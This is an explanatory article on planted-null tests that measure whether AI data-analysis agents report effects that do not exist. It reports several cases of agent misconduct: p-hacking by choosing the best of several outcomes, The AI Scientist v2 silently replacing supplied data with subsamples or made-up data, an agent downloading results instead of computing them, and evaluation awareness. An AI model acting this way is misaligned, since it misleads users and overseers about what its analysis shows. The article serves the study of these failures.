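# Planted-null datasets: testing whether AI data analysts report effects that are not there

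## False positives, p-hacking and outcome switching

A planted-null test measures how often an AI system that analyses data reports an effect that does not exist. The tester builds or alters a dataset so that the effect is exactly zero, gives it to the system with a research question, and counts the effects it reports. The systems tested are data-analysis agents ("agents" for short), which are language models that can read files, write and run code, and report a conclusion from data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

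Any effect reported in a planted-null dataset is false, but the causes differ. Some false findings are due to chance, since even a sound test, run once, produces false positives at a known rate. Others come from running many analyses and keeping the best result. Sometimes the numbers are correct but the written conclusion claims more than they support. Telling these cases apart takes some statistics, most of which was developed before AI agents existed.

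### The p-value when there is no effect

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 16 people to a drug and 16 others to a placebo, then compares the average response of the two groups. The averages will differ a little even if the drug does nothing, because people differ. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, so a small p-value means the data fit that hypothesis poorly. The American Statistical Association warns in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

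By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as "statistically significant", but nothing in the mathematics singles out that number. Wasserstein and Lazar begin with the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journals use it, and scientists use it because they were taught it in college.

When there is no effect, the p-value is uniformly distributed, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose we listed all the differences the drug trial could produce if the drug did nothing, from most to least extreme. The p-value is the position of the observed difference in that list, as a fraction of the list's length. Each entry is equally likely, so the result has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5% and a 50% chance of landing in the top half. Formally, if T is the test statistic, with larger values more extreme, and F is its continuous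 cumulative distribution function under the null hypothesis, then p = 1 − F(T), and Pr(p ≤ u) = u for every u between 0 and 1.

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, simulated this trial 100,000 times with no true difference between the groups. Five per cent of the p-values fell below 0.05, and just as many fell between 0.55 and 0.60. A test with a fixed 5% threshold therefore gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no true difference. Statisticians also call this false-positive rate the test's size. When Colquhoun gave the simulated drug a real effect of one standard deviation, 78% of the tests were significant. This percentage is the detection rate, or power.

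A 5% significance threshold means that about 5% of tests with no real effect will come out significant. The share of significant findings that are false can be much higher. Colquhoun gives an example of 1,000 tests in which 100 effects are real and 80% of those are detected. The tests yield 80 true findings and 45 false ones (5% of the 900 tests with no real effect), so 36% of the findings are false. In a planted-null test that share is always 100%, because there is no real effect to find, so it can't be used to compare analysts. The useful measure is how often they report findings, which can be compared with the 5% expected by chance.

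When there is no real effect, the share of p-values below 0.05 is not always exactly 5%. Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, simulated true null hypotheses with several kinds of data. The share was 4.8% for well-behaved data, 3.7% for strongly skewed data, and 5.6% for yes-or-no outcomes in two groups of 1,000 people, where the p-values bunched at certain values. These departures from 5% are small compared with the increase in false positives caused by searching for a significant result.

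### What searching does to the error rate

A test of a true null hypothesis at the 5% level has a 95% chance of being non-significant. If k such tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k, which is just under 10% for two tests, 37% for nine and 60% for 18. Gunsilius and colleagues built a simulated trial of an employment programme with nine outcomes, from earnings to psychological distress, at each of two follow-ups, making 18 comparisons in all. If the tests were independent and the programme did nothing, an analyst who tried all 18 and reported only the best would have a 60% chance of reporting a significant result.

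Real analyses are seldom independent, though. A specification is one complete set of choices about the outcome, sample, control variables, model and test. Two specifications that share the same people and most of the same variables tend to agree. If two outcomes correlate perfectly, testing both is the same as testing one, and the false-positive rate stays at 5%. As the correlation falls towards zero, the rate rises towards the formula's value. The formula therefore usually gives an upper limit, and the actual rate has to come from simulation.

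P-hacking means trying several specifications and reporting the one that looks significant as if it were the only one. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated four practices then common in psychology. They drew 15,000 samples with no effect, starting from 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of the analyses these practices allowed was significant.

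| Liberty | Below 0.05 | Below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A: two outcomes (correlation 0.5) or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| B: ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| C: controlling for gender, or letting the effect differ by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| D: three conditions, with freedom to drop one | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| A and B | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 8.4% |
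| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

The three tests in the first row are correlated, so their combined false positive rate is lower than the 14.3% expected from independent tests. Constant peeking at the data raises the rate above the one in row B. A researcher who starts with ten observations per group and tests after every further one, up to 50, gets a false positive 22% of the time. The 60.7% is the rate for a researcher who uses every liberty until a result is significant, not an estimate of how many psychologists did so.

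Uri, Joe and Leif (2016), in *Ambitious P-Hacking and P-Curve 4.0*, a blog post by the same three researchers, report that a p-hacker who has reached a p-value of 0.05 needs nine times as many analyses to reach 0.01. With independent tests the ratio would be five, since it takes 20 tests on average to get the first p-value below 0.05 and 100 to get the first below 0.01. Their simulated researcher also had only 96 analyses to try, and often ran out.

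Outcome switching is a form of p-hacking in which the analyst replaces the outcome they set out to test with another that gives a better result. Simmons and colleagues gave a deliberately absurd example. In a first experiment, students who heard a children's song said they felt older than students who heard a control song. In a second, students who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, by birth date, than the control group (p = 0.040). A song cannot change a birth date, so the true effect was zero, much as in a planted null.

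Later, the same paper gave the full account. The second experiment had also asked participants how old they felt, which was the outcome measured in the first experiment. That difference was in the opposite direction and was not significant (p = 0.168). The team had dropped a third song, checked for significance after roughly every ten participants, and adjusted for the age of each participant's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33. Every sentence of the short version was true, and it included everything a journal would have required at the time.

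### Selection without a search

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers who run only one test are often still not safe from these problems. They describe a case between fixing the test before seeing the data, which is safe, and running many tests to report the best, which they call fishing and which is not. In this middle case, the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.

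They imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans solve a maths problem better when it is about health care or about the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher looks at the data, sees which group shows a pattern, and tests that group in good faith.

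In an example from Gunsilius and colleagues, an analyst studying the minimum wage could examine teenagers or adults, and chooses whichever group shows the larger change in employment. Suppose the groups are independent, equally large and equally variable, and the minimum wage affects neither. Testing only the group with the larger change is then equivalent to testing both and keeping the smaller p-value. At a 5% significance threshold, the false-positive rate is 9.75%, even though the analyst runs only one test.

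Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value's meaning depends partly on what the researcher would have done with different data, because a p-value is a statement about data that did not occur. They make this argument while conceding that it can seem unfair to fault researchers for analyses they never ran. The argument is sound, but it is hard to check for human researchers, because they can't go back and analyze a different dataset without having seen the first.

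### A search over 25,920 specifications

An open-source package, *p-hacking-skills*, runs such searches to measure them. One of its test datasets follows the same units over time, with a treatment whose effect is zero by construction. The analysis uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome between treated and untreated units. The package's makers name one specification in advance as the analysis an honest researcher would have committed to, and it gives p = 0.62.

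The package then runs all 25,920 combinations of the choices on its menu in about twelve seconds. Of these, 1,268 (4.9%) are significant at the 5% level, close to what chance gives on average. The best has p = 0.001 and triggers none of the package's warnings about faulty models. The nearest significant specification differs from the honest analysis in only three choices: the definition of the outcome, the fixed effects (separate baselines for units or periods) and the grouping of observations for the standard error.

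The search's p-value of 0.001 is not evidence of an effect, though it would look strong if reported alone. The package repeats the identical search on 200 redraws of the data with no effect, and the chance of finding something at least as significant is 0.637. Correlation between the tests lowers this chance. If the 25,920 tests were independent, a p-value of 0.001 or lower would be almost certain; about a thousand independent tests would give a chance of 0.637.

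The package also simulates a p-hacker who makes up to 60 attempts, starting from the honest specification, changing one choice at a time and keeping any change that lowers the p-value. On this design, the procedure reaches p < 0.05 in 48% of null redraws, in a median of 1.1 seconds. Across four designs, the rate ranges from 33% to 97%. The highest rate is for a design that compares cases on either side of a cut-off, and is partly due to a faulty test among the available options, as well as to chance. In the package's full search of that design, every significant specification paired a corrected estimate with an uncorrected standard error.

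The search is legitimate. The package's makers consider it misconduct to present the search's best result as if it came from a single planned test. Wasserstein and Lazar likewise ask researchers to disclose every analysis they ran and every p-value they computed.

### What the user of an agent sees

An agent can run this kind of search in an ordinary working session. The user puts the data files in a folder and types a request, which may specify a method or just ask for something interesting. The language model writes a command, such as one to list the columns. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes another command. In this way the agent cleans the data, fits a regression, reads the p-value, changes the sample or a control variable, fits the regression again, and eventually writes its report. A log can preserve every step,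 including the specifications the agent discarded, but a user who delegated the work to save time will mostly read the report.

Gunsilius and colleagues read the logs. In one session, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna was given survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state and asked to lead with the most compelling finding. It ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.0123). The further regressions appear in the log as a "breadth check". If immigration were unrelated to all six outcomes, and the outcomes were independent, the smallest of the six p-values would be 0.0123 or lower about 7% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.0123)^6).

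Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey. They asked one for evidence that vitamin D is associated with less depression and the other for evidence of no correlation. Each agent reported the result it was asked for, with p = 0.0006 and p = 0.855 respectively. The reports contradict each other less than those p-values suggest, because the first agent's estimate of −0.045 points on a depression scale per 10 units of vitamin D falls within the second agent's confidence interval, which is −0.050 to 0.060 in the same units. But a user who saw only one report could not tell that another defensible analysis had reached a different conclusion.

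*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined how much the log helps in machine-learning research. A language model audited the output of two automated research systems for faults that included selective reporting. Its judgements were right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

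## How a null is planted and how the answer is scored

If testers already know that the true effect is zero, they can skip the work of finding out from a log whether an agent searched for its result. They can obtain data with no true effect in five ways, which differ in how much of a real dataset they keep and in how certain it is that the effect is zero.

### Five sources of a zero effect

| Source | What it preserves | What it destroys | How certain the zero is |
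|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | Whatever the tester programs in | The irregularities of real data | Exact, if the simulator has no hidden pattern |
| Randomly assigned treatment, shuffled | Outcomes, background variables and the links among them | Links between the treatment and everything else | Exact |
| New column for an imaginary treatment | The whole original dataset | Nothing | Exact for the new column only |
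| Every column shuffled independently | The values within each column | All links between columns | Exact for any question about such links |
| Published null result | The whole original dataset | Nothing | An estimate near zero |

An exact zero describes the process that produced the data, not any one sample, so chance false positives remain.

Simulation gives the tester the most control. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) generates stock returns from the equation r(t+1) = μ + βx(t) + ε(t+1), where x(t) is the value of a predictor one month earlier and ε is random noise. Setting β to zero makes the predictor useless. Thirty of the 110 null datasets also contain a trap, a useless predictor that drifts slowly and whose shocks correlate with those of the returns. This combination can bias an ordinary regression.

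A simulator can also contain a pattern its maker did not intend. In an earlier version, Liu drew the noise from a limited pool of real market data, so sequences of returns repeated. Some agents submitted models that matched a repeated sequence and used it to forecast the next return. Those returns were partly predictable even with β at zero, and an agent that reported this was right. Liu therefore took the main error rates from datasets with normally distributed noise.

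Shuffling the treatment assignments keeps more of the real data's structure, including skewed variables and correlated outcomes. If the experimenters assigned the treatment at random, any other random assignment was just as possible, so the shuffled dataset looks like a rerun of the experiment with a treatment that does nothing. Gunsilius and colleagues did this with data from a workplace wellness programme and from an experiment that gave mothers financial information. The tester has to follow the original assignment scheme, so if the experimenters randomised within each site, the shuffle must stay within sites too.

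*CONFIRM* (2026), which tests reporting rules for brain-scan research, shuffles diagnoses in some of its datasets. Because diagnoses are not assigned at random, patients and healthy volunteers may also differ in other ways, such as which scanner was used. Shuffling removes those differences too, which makes the data easier to analyse correctly than the originals. The benchmark therefore includes separate cases in which the two groups are spread unevenly across scanning sites. The four existing methods it tested accepted between 79% and 100% of the claims in these cases. The cases are not planted nulls, since a real effect may exist beneath the scanner differences, but unlike shuffled labels, they can show whether a method mistakes scanner differences for an effect of diagnosis.

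For a third study, a survey experiment on ethical purchasing, Gunsilius and colleagues added a column for a randomised intervention that never took place. All the real relationships remain in the file, so an agent that analyses other columns may report a real one. The scorer therefore has to check which effect the report is about.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, shuffle every column independently. This works on any table, whether or not it comes from an experiment, but it can produce absurd rows, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. It also makes outcomes that correlate in real data independent, so an analyst who searches nine outcomes is more likely to find at least one false positive. The chance rises to nearly 37%, the figure for independent tests. Rewolinski and colleagues leave to future work any shuffles that keep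 a realistic structure among the background variables.

Data from studies with published null results need no alteration, but such studies are scarce. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics report only null findings in their abstracts. A null result also doesn't establish that the true effect is zero. Suppose a study estimates that a programme raised employment by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 5. The result is not significant, yet a true effect of 3 points would fit the data well. An agent that p-hacks these data and reports a positive effect may therefore be correct.

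The null has to be in place before the agent starts, whatever its source. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that a control must pass through the whole analysis, including the selection of results, or it will understate false positives. The understatement can be large. In their simulated employment trial, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' finished code on new datasets with no effect and got significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as they should with a sound test. But when an agent chose its own analysis on each null dataset, it reported a significant result 98% of the time.

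### The request, the threshold and the score

Gunsilius and colleagues asked their agents for "one compelling, defensible finding", which presupposes that there is one. Liu asked for a forecasting model that would beat the historical average return, but allowed the agent to give any of three verdicts: its model will beat the average, its model will not, or it found nothing predictable and stopped. Error rates under the first request show how agents behave under pressure to produce a finding, while those under the second show what agents conclude when a negative answer is acceptable.

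Either the tester or the agent can set the significance threshold. Gunsilius and colleagues apply a 0.05 cut-off to the p-value the agent reports. Liu's basic instructions don't specify a level, so an agent that reports an effect in 34% of null datasets is showing how little evidence it requires, not breaking a 5% rule. Liu also ran a conventional regression test on the same datasets at a nominal 5% level. It was positive in 8% of them, so 8% is a fairer benchmark there than 5%.

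Testers must also decide whether to score the p-value, the verdict or the log. Suppose an agent tries 18 outcomes, reports the best one with p = 0.03, and adds that the result would not survive a correction for the other 17. This is a false positive if testers score the p-value, but it may be a correct answer if they score the verdict. Rewolinski and colleagues ask for a number from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"), which records how firm the conclusion is. Calculating a false-positive rate from these numbers requires a cut-off, so they count anything above 50 as a "yes".

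Some benchmarks score an agent against an expert's analysis. *Fisher-R1* (2026) presents 425 hypothesis-testing tasks on real scientific data and checks both the p-value and the conclusion. In one task, GPT-5.4 detected outliers, fitted a linear regression anyway and reported an effect. A rank-based test, which outliers barely influence, was the better choice and found no significant relationship. That result does not prove that the true effect is zero, whereas a planted null guarantees it.

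Only the log shows whether the agent analysed the data it received. Luo and colleagues found that one automated research system, The AI Scientist v2, often replaced the supplied dataset with a small subsample or with data it had made up, without saying so in the finished paper. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that could not run its R code and downloaded the results tables from GitHub instead. Planting a zero in the supplied data does not affect results taken from another source. Liu's agents had no network access, and those used by Gunsilius and colleagues had no search tool and could go online only to read technical documentation.

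Scoring also needs a rule for crashed runs. *CONFIRM* counts a missing verdict as a decision to withhold the claim, so a method that fails to run on a null dataset still gets credit. Gunsilius and colleagues instead dropped the one simulated dataset in a hundred on which the agent's code produced an error.

### Real effects and matched false-positive rates

An agent that always answers "no effect" scores perfectly on planted nulls. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) tested an agent that came close to this. The paper gave several agents hypotheses about which genes regulate an immune-system protein, some with supporting evidence from gene-editing experiments and others paired with shuffled data. ReAct, a general-purpose agent design that alternates between reasoning and running code, made no false-positive errors but detected only 1% of the real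 effects.

A test therefore also needs signal datasets, in which the effect is real and its size is known. In a simulation, the tester sets the effect above zero. Gunsilius and colleagues made their employment programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points in one set of trials and by 9.6 in another. Rewolinski and colleagues start from a real table. They fit a regression, keep its predicted values as the signal, and add enough random noise that the signal accounts for a chosen share, s, of the variance. The standard deviation of the noise must be √((1 − s)/s) times that of the signal, which is three times when s is 10% and about ten times when s is 1%.

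Published findings used as the real effects can be wrong, just as published nulls can. At its strictest setting, *CONFIRM* rejected 59% of the claims that the literature supports, but 87% of those rejected claims had also failed to replicate in a second group of participants. The high rejection rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean poor detection, because some of the "real" effects may not exist or may be too small for these datasets to show.

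When a dataset contains a known effect, an agent can correctly report an effect but choose the wrong variable. Liu counts any positive verdict on a signal dataset as a detection, whichever predictor the agent chose. In the employment trials with the smaller effect, the agent reported a significant result in all 99 datasets, but in 12 it had picked an outcome that the programme did not affect.

Detection rates are hard to compare when false-positive rates differ, because an analyst can detect more effects by demanding less evidence. A simple two-sided test that detects 80% of real effects at the 5% level detects 97% of them if the threshold is loosened to 34%. An agent that detects 90% of the effects with a false-positive rate of 34% is therefore worse than the test at that same rate, even though it detects more effects than the test does at 5%.

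A comparison at matched false-positive rates takes this into account. The tester measures how often the agent reports an effect on null datasets, then adjusts the significance level of a conventional test until the test reports effects on them equally often. Both then analyse signal datasets, and the one with the higher detection rate is better at telling signal from noise. Liu applied this method to four agents. The method fails when an agent reports no false positives, since no usable significance level gives a rate of zero. This happened with GPT-6.1 Sol after Liu told it to use a 5% standard.

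### How many datasets a test needs

Liu's agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 reported an effect in 37 of 110 null datasets, or 34%. Another 110 datasets would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty by collecting every true rate p that is compatible with the observed share p̂, meaning every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is computed from p itself, as √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives

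(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

For 37 out of 110, p̂ is 0.336 and z²/n is 0.035. The interval is centred at (0.336 + 0.017)/1.035 = 0.342. The square-root term is 0.0459, so the half-width is 1.96 × 0.0459/1.035 = 0.087. The interval runs from 25% to 43%.

The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but is unreliable when p̂ is near zero. For an agent with no positives in 110 datasets, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent never errs. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3%.

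With 110 datasets it is easy to tell 34% from 5%, but harder to tell 10% from 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent's true rate is 10% and not 5%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, a tester needs about

n = ((1.96√(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84√(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05)² ≈ 185

datasets. A one-sided test needs about 150. Comparing two agents with true rates of 5% and 10% takes about 435 datasets for each, if they analyse separate sets. With only 34 datasets, the number Gunsilius and colleagues made from each real study, three positives would give a rate of 9% and an interval from 3% to 23%.

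Rerunning the agent on the same dataset adds much less information than running it on a new one. Liu ran the Opus agent three times on each of 20 null datasets, and all three verdicts agreed for 80% of them. If a chance pattern in a dataset misleads the agent once, it tends to do so again.

### Recognised data, contradictions and signs of a test

Language models are trained on public text, including public datasets. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables verbatim. Recognising a dataset could raise or lower an agent's error rate. The agent might recall a study's published effect and report it after a shuffle has removed it, or it might recognise a much-debated dataset and become more careful. Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may have seen their 11 datasets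 in training.

Testers can check in advance whether a model already knows a public table. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) proposes asking the model to complete records from the table, or to judge whether a record exists, and comparing its answers with those of simpler, non-neural methods. Testers can also mask the data. Liu rescaled every predictor at random and flipped the sign of some. Gunsilius and colleagues renamed the variables in their three studies, changed the years, and removed proper nouns and free-text answers. They then searched the logs of 24,542 sessions for the studies' authors and titles and found no mention of them.

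The same researchers also tested whether recognizing the data affected the analysis. They used data with no planted null, from a well-known survey of fast-food restaurants before and after a rise in the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the original paper in 18.7% of its logs. It was no more likely to choose an analysis when the p-value was small. Recognition probably does not explain this, because the model behaved almost identically on a masked version of the data.

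Masking and resampling can cause problems if the documentation no longer matches the data. In their first experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents a random subsample of a dataset with the original codebook, which stated the full sample size. The agents noticed the discrepancy and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile it. The researchers then updated the codebook's numbers for each subsample. Rewolinski and colleagues deliberately created a mismatch by swapping column names without changing their descriptions. Of the harmless-looking changes they tried, this one tended to alter the agents' conclusions the most.

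Duplicated rows can also reveal that a dataset has been resampled. The bootstrap, a standard way to make new datasets from an old one, draws rows at random and puts each one back before the next draw. A bootstrap copy of a 2,000-row table has only about 1,264 distinct rows, and the rest are repeats. The repeats don't matter for most estimators, but an agent that inspects the file may notice them and start removing duplicates or questioning the data. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore drew smaller samples without putting rows back, so that no row could be drawn twice.

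An agent may also realise that the whole task is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists cues that models mention in their reasoning, including rigid task formats, invented names and benchmarks they remember. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) identifies tools for submitting an answer as another cue. Planted-null tasks have several of these features. Masking makes the problem worse, because a table with columns called "feature1" and "feature2" is hard to recognise but looks artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined had internal states that differed between evaluations and ordinary use.

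It is still unclear whether agents analyse data differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Liu, Gunsilius and colleagues, and Rewolinski and colleagues did not vary this. An agent that suspects a test might take more care, in which case planted nulls would understate the errors users get. It might also assume that a test question has an answer to find, and search harder. The nearest evidence compares artificial data with realistic data. GPT-6-Luna reported significant results on 98% of the simulated null datasets and 97% of those made from real studies, but both rates are so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference to appear.

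## Stock returns with nothing to predict

Liu's agents could answer that they had found nothing, and they made false reports much less often than GPT-6-Luna did. This lower rate makes it possible to see differences between models and between instructions. The agents had to determine whether anything an investor can observe this month helps forecast next month's stock return, which is an old question in finance. The usual benchmark is the historical mean, which forecasts that next month's return will equal the average return over all past months.

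That benchmark is hard to beat. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) retested 29 variables that earlier papers had proposed as predictors. More than a third no longer had a significant relationship with returns even in-sample, meaning in the data used to fit the model. Half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample, meaning on data not used to fit it. Real predictability is small where it exists, but *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) found it large enough to matter economically. The paper also found that a variable that truly predicts returns can forecast badly for a long time.

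### The simulated market

Each of Liu's datasets holds 700 months of returns and eight unnamed candidate predictors. Returns follow the equation given earlier, r(t+1) = μ + βx(t) + ε(t+1), where x is the one candidate that may matter. A second equation generates x:

x(t+1) = φx(t) + u(t+1)

φ is the share of x that carries over from one month to the next, either 0.5 or 0.95. The shocks ε and u are either uncorrelated or have a correlation of −0.8. A negative correlation is realistic for a variable such as the ratio of dividends to prices, which rises when prices fall. If φ is also high, the correlation makes an ordinary regression overestimate β.

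β determines the population R², the share of the variance in returns that x would explain if the data were unlimited. Liu uses R² values of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1%. Even at 1%, the signal is weak, because the predictable part of monthly returns has a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3 for the returns themselves.

Four values of R², two of φ and two correlations make 16 conditions, with 20 datasets in each. Another 30 null datasets contain the slowly drifting trap described earlier, which brings the total to 350 datasets, 110 of them null. The other seven candidates in each dataset are always unrelated to returns.

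An agent states a provisional verdict and a probability before it sees any data. It then works in Python, with up to 40 calls for running code and logging the specifications it tries. Finally, it submits the code for its model, the probability that the model will beat the historical mean, and one of the three permitted verdicts. Only a predicted win counts as positive. A separate program refits the model every 12 months and scores its forecasts over 360 later months that the agent never sees.

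Liu tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model that ran on a single workstation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents Terra as the fast, efficient option, at half Sol's price.

### A regression test corrected for nine tries

The comparison test runs nine regressions on the same 700 months. Eight relate next month's return to one of the candidates, and the ninth relates it to the average return over the past year. The standard errors allow for changing volatility and for errors correlated over time. To correct for running nine regressions, Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, and stops if the p-value is larger. The test is positive if any regression passes, so only this first comparison matters.

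With a population R² of 1% and 700 months of data, the true predictor's t-statistic is typically about √(700 × 0.01/0.99) ≈ 2.7. It usually exceeds the 1.96 required by an uncorrected test. The corrected test requires about 2.8, so even the strongest signal in the experiment would pass only about half the time.

The test checks whether any of the nine variables is related to returns in the 700 months, whereas the agent predicts whether its own model will win in the months that follow. In a null dataset the answer should be no in both cases, because a model has nothing to exploit. When a weak predictor exists, an agent may find it but estimate its effect so imprecisely that it rightly doubts its model will win, which Liu's scoring counts as a missed detection.

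### Verdicts under neutral instructions

| Share of datasets with a positive verdict | Opus | Sol | Terra | Qwen3-32B | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor (110 datasets) | 34% | 16% | 44% | 35% | 8% |
| R² of 0.25% (80) | 42% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 22% |
| R² of 0.5% (80) | 57% | 40% | 59% | 40% | 31% |
| R² of 1% (80) | 74% | 57% | 84% | 44% | 56% |

All four agents reported effects in null datasets more often than the test gave a positive result. When an agent and the test disagreed, the agent was almost always the one that was positive. Opus was positive and the test negative in 28 null datasets, and the reverse never happened. Terra was positive and the test negative in 40, and the reverse happened once. The trap made little difference. Opus reported an effect in 27% of the null datasets that contained it and 36% of those that did not.

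Most of Opus's false positives came from chance patterns. In 41 of the 80 null datasets without the trap, the best candidate was significant at the 5% level before any correction. Opus reported an effect in 63% of those 41, which accounts for about 26 of its 29 false positives in this group. By chance, such candidates were somewhat more common here than usual, since Liu found one in only 39% of a much larger set of simulated null datasets. If the share here had also been 39%, Opus's false positive rate for these datasets would have been closer to 29% than the observed 36%, still far above the test's rate.

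The agents had the relevant statistical knowledge. In an earlier round of experiments, on returns built from real market shocks, 14 of Opus's 15 false positives came from sessions in which it had mentioned multiple testing or data snooping (searching the same data until something turns up). It mentioned them in only a third of the sessions in which it correctly reported nothing. Opus seems to raise the problem mainly when it has a candidate effect to defend, and then to report the effect anyway. Longer searches don't explain the errors either. On the main datasets, Opus logged a median of six specifications before a false positive and five before a correct negative, and the medians for the two OpenAI models were equally close.

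The agents lacked a strict standard of evidence, and the neutral instructions didn't set one. In all 3,990 runs under neutral, optimistic or skeptical instructions, the three commercial models gave a positive verdict exactly when they put the chance of winning at 50% or more. This "more likely than not" rule is sensible for some decisions, and an investor choosing between two forecasts might prefer it to a 5% test.

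The agents did not meet that standard on the main datasets, though. When Opus predicted that its model would beat the historical mean, the model did so 41% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol and 35% for Terra. These success rates depend on the mix of datasets, and an agent cannot tell which mix it has been given. In the earlier round, which included stronger signals, the rates were between 70% and 79%.

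### Detection at the same false-positive rate

Terra had the highest detection rate in the bottom row of the table, 28 percentage points above the test's, because it reported effects more readily. It also reported an effect in 42% of the 80 null datasets without the trap. When Liu loosened the test's threshold until it was positive in 42% of simulated null datasets, the test detected about 87% of the predictors with an R² of 1%, slightly more than Terra's 84%. Opus's and Sol's detection rates were each about 10 percentage points below that of a test with the same false-positive rate.

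None of these three differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. The agents did better relative to the test under a second way of matching the false-positive rates, which used only the null datasets that the agents had analysed. Those datasets contained unusually many misleading candidates, so the test needed a stricter threshold to match the agents' rates and detected fewer effects. On this measure Opus was 6 points ahead of the test, Sol 1 behind and Terra 11 ahead, but the 95% interval for Terra ran from 2 points behind to 24 ahead. The experiment can't rule out a useful advantage for Terra, but it gives no good evidence of one.

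Qwen3-32B was clearly worse than the test, by 42 points on the first measure and 26 on the second. It reported a positive result about as often without a predictor as with the strongest one. Some of this was a failure to handle the task. The model had to resubmit its final model file at least once in 86% of runs, and only 74% of runs ended with a file that would execute.

The design favours the test over the agents. Each dataset has at most one true predictor, its effect is linear, and one of the nine regressions examines that relationship. Agents had no chance to show whether they could combine several weak predictors or recognise a nonlinear pattern. The result therefore applies to a problem that the right textbook method handles well, and agents might compare better with that method on messier problems.

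### A 5% standard in one sentence

Liu then added a sentence instructing the agent to predict a win only if it would reject the hypothesis of no out-of-sample predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for every specification it had evaluated. The sentence did not specify a test or a correction method. Under this rule, Opus, Sol and Terra analysed the 110 null datasets and the 80 with an R² of 1%. Liu also repeated the neutral runs for Sol and Terra, in case OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime, so their neutral rates differ slightly from those above.

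| | False positives, neutral | False positives, 5% rule | Detection, neutral | Detection, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Across the three models, 100 verdicts on null datasets changed from positive to negative, and none changed the other way. The agents could evidently apply a stricter standard when asked. It is less clear whether they hold the false-positive rate at exactly 5%, since the interval for Opus reaches 8%.

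Some loss of detection is unavoidable. A weak predictor can have the same p-value as a useless one that looks good by chance, so a threshold that excludes most of the useless ones will also exclude many weak predictors. Opus lost no more than it had to. Under the rule, it detected 45% of the predictors, with a false-positive rate of 3.8% in the null datasets without the trap. A corrected regression test with the same false-positive rate detects about 39%. Sol and Terra lost more than they had to, detecting only 6% and 15%, while even a test strict enough to give false positives only 1% of the time detects about 25%.

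The wording may be part of the reason. It specifies *out-of-sample* predictability, and an agent that takes this literally will fit its model on some of the 700 months and test it on the rest, which wastes data. In the earlier round, Liu tried such a procedure with a correction for testing several candidates. It detected 9% of the predictors that had an R² of 1%, while the corrected regression on all 700 months detected 34% in the same datasets. Liu does not report which tests Sol and Terra chose under the rule, so this explanation is a guess.

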